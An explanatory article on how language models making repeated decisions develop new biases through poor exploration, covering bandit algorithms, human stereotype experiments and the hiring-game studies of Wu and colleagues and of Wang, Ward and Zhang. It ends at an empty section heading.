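# Reducing learned biases in language models that make repeated decisions

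## How repeated choice can produce a bias

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue any text it is given. Organisations increasingly use these models to make a series of decisions, such as recommending applicants for one job opening after another. The model often receives the result of each decision before it makes the next, so its input includes a record of past choices and results. This record changes the model's behaviour, although its weights (the numerical parameters set during training) stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

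With this kind of feedback, the model sees how the applicant it recommended performed but learns nothing about the applicants it passed over. A model that settles early on one option, or on one group of people, therefore stops collecting the evidence that could correct it. A *learned bias* is an unsupported preference that a model forms in this way, from the outcomes of its own earlier choices during a task. An *inherited bias* is one that it brings to the task from its training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that removing inherited biases is not enough, because the models they tested formed new ones about invented groups during a simulated hiring task. The mechanism they point to long predates language models and needs few conditions to start.

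### The bandit task

Statisticians study repeated choice with partial feedback as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the basic example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), a gambler faces K levers. Lever k pays 1 with probability $\theta_k$ and 0 otherwise. These probabilities are fixed but unknown to the gambler, who sees only the chosen lever's payout each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the field to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson, motivated by clinical trials. In hiring, a lever stands for a group of applicants and a payout for a successful hire. This model is crude because it ignores everything about a person except the group label, but it isolates the label's effect.

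The gambler has two reasons to pull a lever. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on the evidence so far. *Exploration* means choosing an option in order to learn about it, although another looks better now. Exploration costs something today and may pay later, and the usual measure of how well a rule trades one against the other is *regret*: the reward lost, summed over rounds, compared with always choosing the truly best option. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gives the standard definition. Write $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best option, $\Delta_i$ for the amount by which option i falls short of it, and $N_i$ for the number of rounds in which the learner chooses option i. Expected regret is then

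$$R = \sum_i \Delta_i \, E[N_i].$$

If one group succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%, each choice of the second yields 0.2 fewer successes on average. If both succeed 90% of the time, every $\Delta_i$ is zero, so regret is zero whatever the learner chooses. A recommender that picks group A forty times out of forty has the same regret as one that splits its picks evenly. Regret, the standard performance measure in the bandit literature, therefore does not measure bias between equally successful groups, and an algorithm with low regret can still develop such a bias.

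### Greedy choice, UCB1 and Thompson sampling

The beta distribution is a convenient way for a learner to estimate an option's success rate from yes-or-no outcomes. It has two parameters, α and β. Under Beta(1,1), every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each success with an option adds one to its α, each failure adds one to its β, and the estimated success rate is α/(α+β). An untried option keeps its initial parameters.

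*Greedy choice* picks the option with the highest estimate each time and breaks ties arbitrarily. It can go wrong even when the options really differ. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy learner ten thousand times on three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and in some runs it got stuck on a poor one. Two early successes with the 0.7 option were enough, because the estimates for the other two were still at their starting value of 0.5. However, *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that greedy choice beats state-of-the-art rules when there are very many options, because the learner tries many of them without deliberately exploring, as it drops those that disappoint. With four groups of applicants, a greedy learner would get little of this exploration.

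The simplest fix is to choose at random in a small fraction ε of rounds. This "ε-greedy" rule keeps trying options that are almost certainly bad, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) reports that its regret over T rounds is on the order of $T^{2/3}$ even with the best setting of ε.

UCB1, the work of Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, explores more selectively. The letters stand for upper confidence bound. The learner tries each option once and from then on picks the option i with the largest value of

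$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_i}},$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average reward from option i so far, $T_i$ the number of times the learner has tried it, and t the number of rounds. The second term is an allowance for uncertainty. It shrinks as trials of the option accumulate and creeps up while the learner looks elsewhere. Suppose a learner has tried A ten times with nine successes, and B once, without success. At t = 11 the score for A is 0.9 + 0.69 = 1.59, and the score for B is 0 + 2.19. UCB1 tries B again. As *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out, in an endless run even a bad option gets infinitely many trials, because ln t never stops rising. The price is modest: Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives a bound on regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no rule can improve on logarithmic growth in general.

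*Thompson sampling* uses chance instead of an allowance. In each round, the learner draws a success rate for each option at random from its belief about that option, then picks the option with the highest draw. The probability of choosing an option therefore equals the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has seen 600 successes in 1,000 trials of one option, 400 in 1,000 of another, and 2 in 5 of a third. A greedy learner would stay with the first option almost indefinitely. Thompson sampling chooses the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so nearly all its exploration goes to the option it knows least about.

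### Two equal groups and a greedy learner

In a simple example, members of two groups, A and B, all succeed 90% of the time. A greedy learner starts with a Beta(1,1) prior for each group, so it estimates both success rates at 1/2 and happens to break the tie in favour of A.

The first hire succeeds nine times in ten. When it does, the belief about A becomes Beta(2,1), with an estimated success rate of 2/3 against 1/2 for B, so the learner picks A again. It keeps picking A as long as A's successes outnumber its failures. At a 90% success rate, the standard random-walk formula gives a one-in-nine chance that failures ever catch up with successes, so in eight cases out of nine the learner never tries B. After forty rounds with 36 successes, its estimate for A is 37/42, or 0.88, which is close to the true rate, while its estimate for B is still 0.5, far from B's true rate.

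The first hire fails one time in ten. The belief about A then becomes Beta(1,2), with an estimate of 1/3. This is below B's 1/2, so the learner moves to B. If B's first hire succeeds, B's estimate rises to 2/3. The learner will then return to A only if B's estimate falls to 1/3, which requires more than twice as many failures as successes with B. This happens in roughly one run in a thousand. In the other runs, A's estimate stays at 1/3 because of one failed hire.

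In both branches, the learner ends up preferring one group even though the groups do not differ. In the first, the learner passes over B because A was good enough that it had no reason to look further. This depends on the high success rate. If both groups succeeded only 10% of the time, the learner would keep switching between them after failures and would see a fair amount of each.

UCB1 would avoid this problem because it tries both groups at the start and returns to whichever it has tried less often. Thompson sampling only partly avoids it. After one success with A, it still picks B one time in three, but after nine straight successes with A, it picks B only one time in eleven, so evidence about B accumulates slowly.

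### Why the error persists

The branch that begins with a failure is an instance of the *hot stove effect*, a term introduced in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001). Someone who has burnt a hand on a hot stove avoids stoves from then on, and so never finds out that most of them are cold. A learner that underestimates an option likewise avoids it and misses the results that would correct the estimate, whereas a learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and learns its true value from the results.

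One might hope that a learner escapes if it merely picks the less favoured option less often. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves otherwise. In his illustration a learner samples an option twice. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 1. If the average of the two is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and if it is negative, just one more. Then the learner averages everything it has seen. A first average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 2/12, or about 0.17, because ten fresh samples dilute it. A first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the bad ones last. The final average comes out at −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end below zero. For k first samples, followed by h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected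 error is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)},$$

so it grows with the noise in the payoffs and with the difference between h and l.

The learner takes a plain average, which would be unbiased if the number of samples did not depend on the early results. More careful inference does not entirely remove the problem. Denrell shows that the beliefs of Bayesian learners, who weigh each result by how much data supports it, are right on average across learners, but that with normally distributed payoffs and priors, most individual learners still end up with estimates that are too low. The error shrinks as samples accumulate, but this helps little with an option the learner has mostly stopped sampling.

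### Stereotypes from ordinary exploration

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) applied this reasoning to beliefs about social groups in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. Psychologists usually trace inaccurate stereotypes to motives such as favouring one's own group, to mental shortcuts, or to rare contact with minorities. Bai and colleagues asked whether such stereotypes could arise without any of these.

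The formal model was a bandit with four groups and 40 rounds. Every group rewarded an interaction with probability 0.9, and the simulated agent began with a Beta(1,1) prior for each. The agent used Thompson sampling, which is a harder test than greedy choice because it explores. Across 50 simulations, the agent still concentrated on one group and rated that group above the rest. Chance results in the first few rounds determined which group it favoured. When the agent had to meet groups at random, it estimated their success rates more accurately. When the groups had different success rates (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9), Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the rates well. A Beta(10,1) prior in favour of one group made the agent settle sooner.

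The first experiment put 399 people recruited online into the same situation. In a game set in the fictional Toma City, they chose helpers from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and earned a cent for each success. Some participants picked their helpers, while the program assigned helpers to others at random. In the most relevant conditions, all groups succeeded 90% of the time and participants had heard nothing about them beforehand. The 55 people who chose their helpers picked their favourite group 22 times on average and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. These averages add up to 44 choices rather than 40, so they should be taken as approximate. These participants estimated that the groups would help 86, 67, 57 and 42 times out of 100. The 45 people with random assignments met each group ten times and estimated 93, 88, 83 and 76.

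Even the second set of answers has a gap of 17 points between top and bottom, probably because of chance. If people accurately reported what they saw in ten meetings per group, the gap between the highest and lowest of each person's four figures would average about 18 points. The gap among those who chose for themselves is much larger, at 44 points.

The second experiment, with 2,005 people, tested which part of choosing causes the bias. In two additional conditions, instead of choosing, participants watched a sequence of helpers that another person had picked, with that person's rewards either in the original order or shuffled.

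| Condition (about 500 people each) | Estimated successes per 100, by group | Standard deviation of a person's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 12.93 |
| Watched another's choices, rewards in order | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 14.28 |
| Watched another's choices, rewards shuffled | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 12.75 |
| Met groups at random | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 8.82 |

People who watched a lopsided sequence formed at least as large a bias as those who had produced it, which the researchers had not predicted. This suggests that the bias came from the selective sample rather than from a sense of control or a wish to justify one's own choices. The effect on beliefs was much smaller than in the first experiment (0.43 standard deviations, compared with 1.14), but the effect on choices was similar (1.06, compared with 1.15).

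Bai, Fiske and Griffiths conclude that adaptive exploration is enough to produce inaccurate stereotypes, without motive, limited memory or unequal samples. By unequal samples they mean an unequal supply, such as one group being rarer than another. The learner still samples the groups unequally through its own choices, and this produces the bias. The simulation is the main support for the claim about motive and memory, because its algorithm has no group loyalties and forgets nothing. The human participants may well have had group loyalties and limited memory, and the experiments show only that people behave in line with the model. Because the groups were invented, the experiments also can't establish much about how much of any real stereotype arises this way.

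### Learned and inherited bias

Inherited bias has a different source and is well documented. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) describes models that acquired the biases of partisan Twitter posts after further training on them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reported human behaviour even where the reports clearly did not indicate what people preferred. Such biases are also hard to remove completely. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, report that models can pass explicit tests for social bias and still have implicit biases.

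If developers did remove a model's inherited biases, the model would have the same neutral expectation about every group. The greedy learner above also started this way, with Beta(1,1) for both A and B, and became biased through its own choices. Removing inherited biases therefore wouldn't solve the sampling problem, but starting without a bias does help. Participants in Toma City who had read beforehand that one group was wealthy and generous ended with more divided estimates than those who had read nothing.

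Some tests that detect inherited bias miss learned bias. Asking a fresh model a single question cannot reveal a preference that takes twenty rounds to form. Pooling results over many runs can also hide the bias, because which group becomes the favourite depends on early luck. One run may favour the Tufa and the next the Weki, so the pooled results look balanced even though each run is lopsided.

A remedy can change a model's choices, its stated beliefs about the groups, or the rewards it earns, and changing one need not change the others. An instruction to treat all groups as equal may alter what the model says when asked without altering its choices. A quota evens out the choices, but the model's stated estimates will improve only if it uses the new results. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths measured choices and beliefs separately for a similar reason, and found them related but far from interchangeable.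 The correlation between the evenness of a person's choices and the spread of that person's estimates was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.40 in the second. The effect on rewards depends on the groups' success rates, which the learner does not know at the outset. An even split over forty rounds loses no successes if two groups both succeed 90% of the time, but if the rates are 90% and 70%, it yields four fewer successes on average than always choosing the better group.

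## The hiring experiment with invented groups

In the Toma City game, people picked helpers for only one kind of work. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths later turned it into a hiring game with many different jobs, which Wu and colleagues gave to language models. With many jobs, a learner can go wrong in a new way, by giving every group an equal share of the work but sending each group into a different kind of work.

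### The consultant's task

The prompt gives the model the role of a hiring consultant in Toma City, where the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki each come from their own ancestral village. The mayor wants recommendations for 40 positions. Each round presents one job opening and a new applicant from each village, with no other information about the four people. The model picks one applicant and earns one point if that person was a good fit, and none otherwise. The instructions offer a bigger bonus for more points. By round 30, the model's input contains the previous 29 hires and their results.

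The program draws each opening at random from twenty jobs. The jobs fall into four classes of five, based on warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. Doctors and teachers rank high on both. Lawyers and bankers rank high on competence only, childcare aides and waiters rank high on warmth only, and janitors and dishwashers rank low on both. The instructions list the jobs by class but do not label the classes.

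Wu and colleagues set the chance of success at 0.9 for every village in every job, so there was no pattern to find. They ran the game 30 times per setting, with two forms of prompt. One has the model answer at once, and the other has it write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). For comparison, they used 200 people from the earlier hiring study, who came from an online research panel and played under the same success rates.

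The paper has four versions. The authors posted the first in November 2025 and the latest on 6 July 2026, the day before they presented the work in ICML's *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability*, a session at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The versions differ in which models they cover. The January 2026 version names sixteen:

- OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3
- Google's Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 Flash
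- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet
- Meta's Llama 3.2 in three sizes, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick
- Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in two sizes
- DeepSeek-R1

The conference version covers fifteen models, according to Yildirim (2026) in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists the newest as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which appears in the January version.

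### The stratification index

*Stratification* is the degree to which a series of decisions sorts groups into different kinds of job. Wu and colleagues measure it with a stratification index, SI:

$$SI = E_r\Big[H(U_J) - E_g\big[H(p_{g,r})\big]\Big].$$

Here $p_{g,r}$ gives the shares of group g's hires that went to each of the four job classes in run r, and $U_J$ is an even split over the classes. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of shares is:

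$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j.$$

An even split over four classes has an entropy of 2 bits, and a group with all its hires in one class has an entropy of 0. The index is the average shortfall from 2 bits, taken over groups within each run and then over runs. A run in which the Tufa are hired as doctors therefore does not cancel out a run in which they are hired as janitors.

Suppose in one run the model hires from each group ten times. Eight of the Tufa hires are for jobs in the doctors' class and two are in the lawyers' class. The Aima split is the reverse. All ten Reku hires are in the childcare aides' class, and all ten Weki hires are in the janitors' class. The entropy for the Tufa is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72, and the Aima have the same. The entropy for the other two groups is 0. The average is 0.36, so the index is 2 − 0.36 = 1.64.

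Wu and colleagues prove that when the four job classes come up equally often, the index equals the mutual information between group and job class. This is the number of bits that a hired person's village reveals about the kind of job they got. Some simple patterns give a sense of the scale:

| How each group's ten hires divide among the four job classes | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 |
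| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 1.08 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Random hiring scores above zero because ten hires rarely divide evenly among four classes. If each of a group's ten hires is equally likely to be in any class, the group's expected entropy is about 1.75 bits. That gives an index of 0.25, which matches the paper's random baseline. The baseline falls towards zero as the number of hires increases.

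The index does not detect the kind of favouritism that the greedy learner with two groups showed. A model that gave all forty jobs to the Tufa would spread the Tufa over all four classes and score close to zero, even though the other three villages got no jobs. A low score therefore means only that the model did not sort groups by type of job.

### Scores for people and models

In the January version, people score 0.84, the models average 1.39 and o3 scores 1.83. Tech Brew reports that models scored 65% higher than people in the July version, which matches the 65% gap between 0.84 and 1.39. People fall between the second and third patterns in the table, with seven or eight of each group's ten hires in a single class. The average model falls between the third and fourth. In a typical o3 run, only one or two of the forty hires would depart from a perfect division of labour between the villages.

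A useful baseline for these figures is a learner that sticks with its first success. It treats the four job classes as separate problems, picks a group at random in each, and never changes. By chance, the same group will often be picked for two classes, which lowers the index. The average over all possible outcomes is about 1.32, if each group counts in proportion to its hires. The models' average of 1.39 is close to this. The score for o3 is far above it, so o3's choices in one class must depend on what it has done in the others. Tech Brew gives an example of how this can happen. After one hire failed as a doctor, a model changed how it treated that group in two classes, no longer hiring its members as doctors and hiring them as janitors instead.

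The jobs each group is sorted into vary between runs, as expected if early luck decides the sorting. Wu and colleagues measure this variation with a second index, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the same group's job distributions in different runs. The distance, in base-2 units, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A model that sorted the groups completely but at random each time would average 0.75.

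The clearest evidence comes from a comparison in which the researchers replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that Americans stereotypically associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still stratified applicants heavily, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52. But the variation between runs was only 0.14 to 0.30, which the researchers describe as substantially lower than with invented groups. The models mostly reproduced an inherited bias about the real groups, so they sent the same groups to the same jobs each time, whereas they had much less bias to inherit about the invented ones.

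It is less certain that the models began with no association at all between villages and kinds of job. To check, Wu and colleagues gave five models a single opening at a time, twenty times for each job, and pooled the 400 first choices. The pooled scores ran from 0.03 to 0.23. Wu and colleagues compare these with the random baseline of 0.25 and conclude that there was no initial association, but that baseline is for a run of 40 hires. The expected score over 400 random hires is only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.23, and Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.19, are well above that when they answer without reasoning first. These scores may come from habits tied to particular jobs, and they are too small beside 1.39 to account for the main result, but they do suggest that some models had slight leanings from the start. The check would also miss a model that preferred one village for every job, for the reason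 given above.

### Larger and newer models

Within a family of models, the larger and newer ones stratify more. Wu and colleagues compare sizes within Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and generations within the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. They attribute the pattern to stronger models drawing more precise inferences from past results. A strong model hires another Tufa doctor because the last one did well, whereas a weak model may choose more or less at random.

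This also means that a low score from a weak model isn't evidence of fairness, because picking at random gives 0.25. Part of the trend may simply be that better models use the feedback more consistently. Some comparisons, such as Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 4 Sonnet, also mix a difference in generation with a difference in size, since Haiku is Anthropic's smaller line. The comparisons within Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 isolate the effect of size better.

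Wu and colleagues report that more advanced models produce more stratification in the hiring game, yet do consistently better on benchmarks such as BBQ, a set of questions about social groups that a model answers one at a time. A developer who relied on such a benchmark would see bias falling from one generation to the next and miss the rise in stratification.

The evidence on 2026 models is thin. Tech Brew reports that the researchers tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but gives no separate scores for them, so the detailed results describe models that companies have since replaced. The trend suggests that current models would stratify at least as much, but that is an extrapolation. No one appears to have independently replicated the hiring experiment on any model.

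Wu and colleagues also tried three kinds of intervention. The first changes the model's inputs and settings, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The second changes the structure of the problem, by using different success rates or giving more information about each applicant. The third steers the model through its prompt, with appeals to fairness or an extra payment for variety in hiring.

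### Is it an error if it costs nothing?

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that the models did anything wrong. The models were told to make as many good hires as possible. When the groups are equally good at the jobs, regret is always zero, so a model that gives every doctor's job to the Tufa meets that goal as well as any other. Its behaviour even looks sensible, because an early success is weak evidence that a group suits a job. Following that evidence may help, and it does no harm if the success was due to chance.

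The paper concedes part of this. Its conference version, as Yildirim quotes it, calls the models' tendency "seemingly rational", where the January version had "reasoning-based". The paper's main reply is that reward is the wrong standard. It is concerned with *allocational bias*, the unequal distribution of outcomes and opportunities. Under complete stratification, each village still gets ten of the forty jobs, but a Weki applicant for a doctor's job may have no chance, despite being as likely to succeed as anyone else. Even-handed hiring would give that applicant one chance in four. The score does not count this harm to applicants.

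That reply shows that the outcome is unfair, but not that the model is mistaken about the groups. The stratification index measures only choices, and a model could keep hiring Tufa doctors for convenience without any view on which group makes better doctors.

Wu and colleagues also reply that a model cannot know at the outset that the groups are equal, and that choosing in the same way would lead to mistakes if they were not. To test this, they gave each group one class of job in which it succeeded 90% of the time. In the other three classes, its success rates were 85%, 80% and 75%, in a different order for each group. After the last hire, they asked the model which group was most likely to succeed in each class of job. They ran the test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 30 runs per setting.

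| Group the model named as best | After 40 rounds | After 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The best | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| The second-best | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| The third-best | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| The worst | 23.3% | 18.9% |

Guessing would find the best group 25% of the time. If an employer hired according to the models' 40-round answers, 83.0% of the hires would succeed, compared with 82.5% for random hiring and 90% for always choosing the right group. The models' beliefs were close to worthless in this setting, and acting on them would produce almost three fewer good hires in every forty than always choosing the right group.

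Poor exploration is only part of the explanation, because the task is also very hard. With 40 rounds, each class has about ten openings. A consultant who divided them evenly among the groups would see each group two or three times per class, far too few to tell 90% from 85%. Naming the group with the best record would then be right only about a third of the time, or about 39% of the time with 80 rounds.

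The result at 80 rounds is therefore more informative. An even-handed learner would have gained from the extra rounds, but these two models did not, even though the prompt told them in advance how many rounds they had. This supports the claim that the behaviour can lead to real errors. The evidence would be stronger with more than two models and with larger differences between the groups, which a good learner could reliably detect.

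### Does the prompt invite the model to use the group?

The other objection is that a reader could fairly take the wording of the task as a hint that the villages differ in their talents. The village is the only information the model gets about an applicant, and it has to choose someone. The instructions also say that jobs may require different kinds of skills, and they list the jobs in four sets, one for each village. On this view, the models followed the prompt, and nobody would screen real applicants this way.

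Wu and colleagues ran two more scenarios without points, partly to show that the result does not depend on them. In one, the model is a placement coordinator for the Canadian government who settles refugees in cities across four regions. The refugees belong to the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, real peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus. Each has fewer than 8,000 people, so a model is unlikely to have learned stereotypes about them. In the other scenario, the model is an officer who assigns conscripts from four clans to numbered training camps in four branches of an army. After each assignment, a supervising officer reports whether the conscript adapted well. The models stratified about as much in these scenarios as in the hiring game.

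GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also ran in ReAct, a common framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They made each assignment by calling a tool. The scores were 1.11 and 1.42, so the sorting persists in a set-up closer to how companies deploy such systems.

These tests show that the effect does not depend on the fictional mayor or on the bonus. They do not settle the critic's broader objection, because the group is still the only information about a person, so the hint remains. The more relevant test added each refugee's age and education, and most models then relied less on the ethnic group. This partly supports the objection. Some of the stratification in the basic game exists because the model has no other information. An employer's records usually contain much more, although names and schools can reveal a person's background even when no one states it.

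The comparison with people somewhat weakens the objection. People who played a game with the same hints scored 0.84, so the hints alone do not force a score of 1.39. Language models may still be more inclined than people to treat every detail of a prompt as relevant. Replacing the villages with seed packets would help show whether the social framing matters.

Even if the hint led a model to assume that each village has a special talent, the model had reason to explore more than these models did. The obvious way to find each village's talent is to try all four villages in each class of job before settling on one. With ten openings per class, a consultant who tried each village once and then gave the remaining jobs to a different favourite in each class would produce the pattern 7, 1, 1, 1, with an index of 0.64. The average model scored more than twice that, which is possible only if it often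 settled on a village for a class of job without first trying all the others in that class.

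## Why language models explore too little

At least five faults could make a model settle on one option before trying the others, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

| Possible cause | How it would show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the first-listed option | The same position wins in run after run | Shuffling the order |
| Slow updating | New results barely change the choices | Giving the model accurate running averages |
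| Near-deterministic choice | A tiny lead decides almost every choice | Adding randomness |
| Uneven weighting of good and bad news | A success counts for more than a failure | Computing the estimates outside the model |
| Early commitment | The model settles before weighing the alternatives | More reasoning before the answer |

### Two planets and a hundred visits

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, used a much smaller task than the hiring game. In each of 100 trials, a space explorer looking for gold visits either Planet X or Planet Y. The prompt lists the earlier visits and their results, and the model answers with one letter. Both planets yield gold 25% of the time in one version, while in the other X yields gold 75% of the time and Y 25%. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played both versions 200 times under each of four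 sampling settings.

When the planets were equally good, the models almost always went to X first and soon stopped switching. Under the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek made at least four-fifths of its visits to a single planet in 97% of runs, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. After finding nothing on a visit, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets 3% of the time and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

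A preference for the first-listed planet explains the first visit but not the rest of the run. Gemini made only 61% of its visits to X on average, and in one setting DeepSeek made exactly half, so a large share of the stuck runs were stuck on Y. A player following a simple rule would produce similar figures. It starts with X, changes planet after every failure until its first success, and then never moves again. This player ends up on X in 57% of runs. It switches three times on average and has about 75 failures, so it switches after about 4% of them.

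The version with unequal planets is less informative because the models tried the better planet, X, first. They earned between 72 and 75 successes per run in most settings, compared with 75 for always choosing X. If Y had been the better planet, the same habits might have earned them far fewer successes, but Wang and colleagues did not run that version. They also never swapped the labels, so their results can't distinguish a preference for the letter X from a preference for the first option.

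Shuffling the options is easy and removes any steady advantage of position, but it does not remove other distortions. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) randomised both the letters on their slot machines and the order in which the prompt listed them. The models also saw the result of the machine they had not chosen, so they had no need to explore. The four models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, still tended to value a machine by how it compared with the one it was usually paired with. A machine that pays $20 can then look worse than one that pays $15, if the first was paired with a $25 machine and the second with a $10 machine. In two of five tasks with a neutral list of results, the models favoured such relative winners more than an ideal player would.

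### A learning rule fitted to the choices

To find out what lay behind the rigid choices, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard psychological model of learning to them. It has two parts. The *Rescorla–Wagner rule* gives each option a value V and moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the latest reward r:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + A\,\big(r_t - V_t(a)\big).$$

The learning rate A lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the learner ignores the result, and at 1 it remembers only the latest one. The *softmax rule* then turns the values into a probability of choosing each option. For two planets,

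$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau\,[V(X) - V(Y)]}}.$$

The parameter τ, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. At τ = 0, the learner picks at random, and as τ grows, it gets closer to always picking the option with the highest value.

Suppose both values start at 0, A is 0.15 and τ is 5. The learner visits X and finds gold, which counts as a reward of 1. V(X) rises to 0 + 0.15 × (1 − 0) = 0.15, so the probability of visiting X again is 1/(1 + e^(−0.75)), or 68%. If the next visit to X finds nothing, V(X) falls to 0.1275 and the probability drops only to 65%. The effect of early luck fades more slowly when the learning rate is low. With A = 0.5, the same two visits would have raised the probability to 92% and then lowered it to 78%.

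Typical learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 with equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 with unequal planets. The inverse temperature was above 4.98 in all but one setting. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, and that this combination makes them settle on a fixed policy after a lucky start.

### Is the choice really that deterministic?

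The fitting procedure capped τ at 5, and the estimates were at that limit. The paper's results section calls this finding "genuine over-determinism", but its closing section says the fitted model may be the wrong one.

A rough calculation supports the second reading, because it shows that the fitted rule does not reproduce the models' behaviour. In a run stuck on X, the value of X hovers around 0.25 and the value of Y stays near 0. With τ at 5, the learner would leave X on about 22% of visits. DeepSeek and Gemini left after only 3% of failures, and hardly ever after successes. Matching that would require a τ of about 14.

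The models may be more deterministic than the cap allowed, or they may repeat their last choice out of habit, whatever value they would estimate for it. The fitted rule has no term for habit, so it can't distinguish a player who repeats a choice out of habit through a string of failures from one who learns slowly from failure. The low learning rates may therefore be partly an artefact. Slow learning and habit call for different remedies, because accurate running averages would help a slow learner but not a model that simply repeats itself.

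The sampling settings also caused some of the determinism. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the settings govern how the program picks one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Two of the four configurations used a top-p of 0.5. When the answer is X or Y, one of the letters nearly always has at least half the probability, so the program can pick only that letter. Those two configurations were therefore close to deterministic, regardless of how strongly the model favored either letter.

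The better evidence comes from the setting with temperature and top-p both at 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The models were still rigid at this setting, and with equal planets they chose the same planet again after at least 96% of failures once the first trials were over. They had to answer with a single letter, which gave them no chance to reason, so the result may not hold for models that reason before choosing.

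### Raising the temperature

If a model's choices are too deterministic, the obvious remedy is to raise the temperature. A temperature of T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the neglected planet a probability of 3%. At a temperature of 2, the odds against it shrink from about 32 to 1 to their square root, about 5.7 to 1, so its probability rises to 15%. DeepSeek's behavior with equal planets was close to this, as it switched after about 15% of failures.

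Despite the extra switching, most individual runs still leaned heavily towards one planet. At a temperature of 2, Gemini's visits to X averaged exactly 50%, down from 61% in the strictest setting, because the leanings of different runs cancelled out. The standard deviation between runs was still 36 percentage points, compared with 18 among people who played a similar game and 5 for coin tosses.

The number of successes lost to exploration varied by model. With unequal planets, DeepSeek's total changed little, but Gemini's fell from 74 successes to 50, the number expected from choosing at random. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to invalid answers, which made up around 2% of the total and which they counted as failures. But two invalid answers in a hundred can remove at most two successes, and Gemini still chose the better planet 65% of the time, which should have produced about 57.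 Either invalid answers were much more common in this setting than the reported 2%, or something else went wrong, so the drop to 50 is a poor measure of how much exploration reduces success.

A higher temperature can produce invalid answers, because it raises the chances of every unlikely token, including the many thousands that are neither X nor Y. A program can prevent this by accepting only valid answers. It is harder to fix the other weakness of temperature, that the added randomness doesn't depend on how much the model knows about each option. If the model rates two options equally, it is as likely to choose the one it has tried fifty times as the one it has tried once. The ε-greedy rule has the same weakness. Psychologists call this *random exploration*, as opposed to *directed exploration*, in which the learner picks an option because it knows little about it.

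### Good news and bad news

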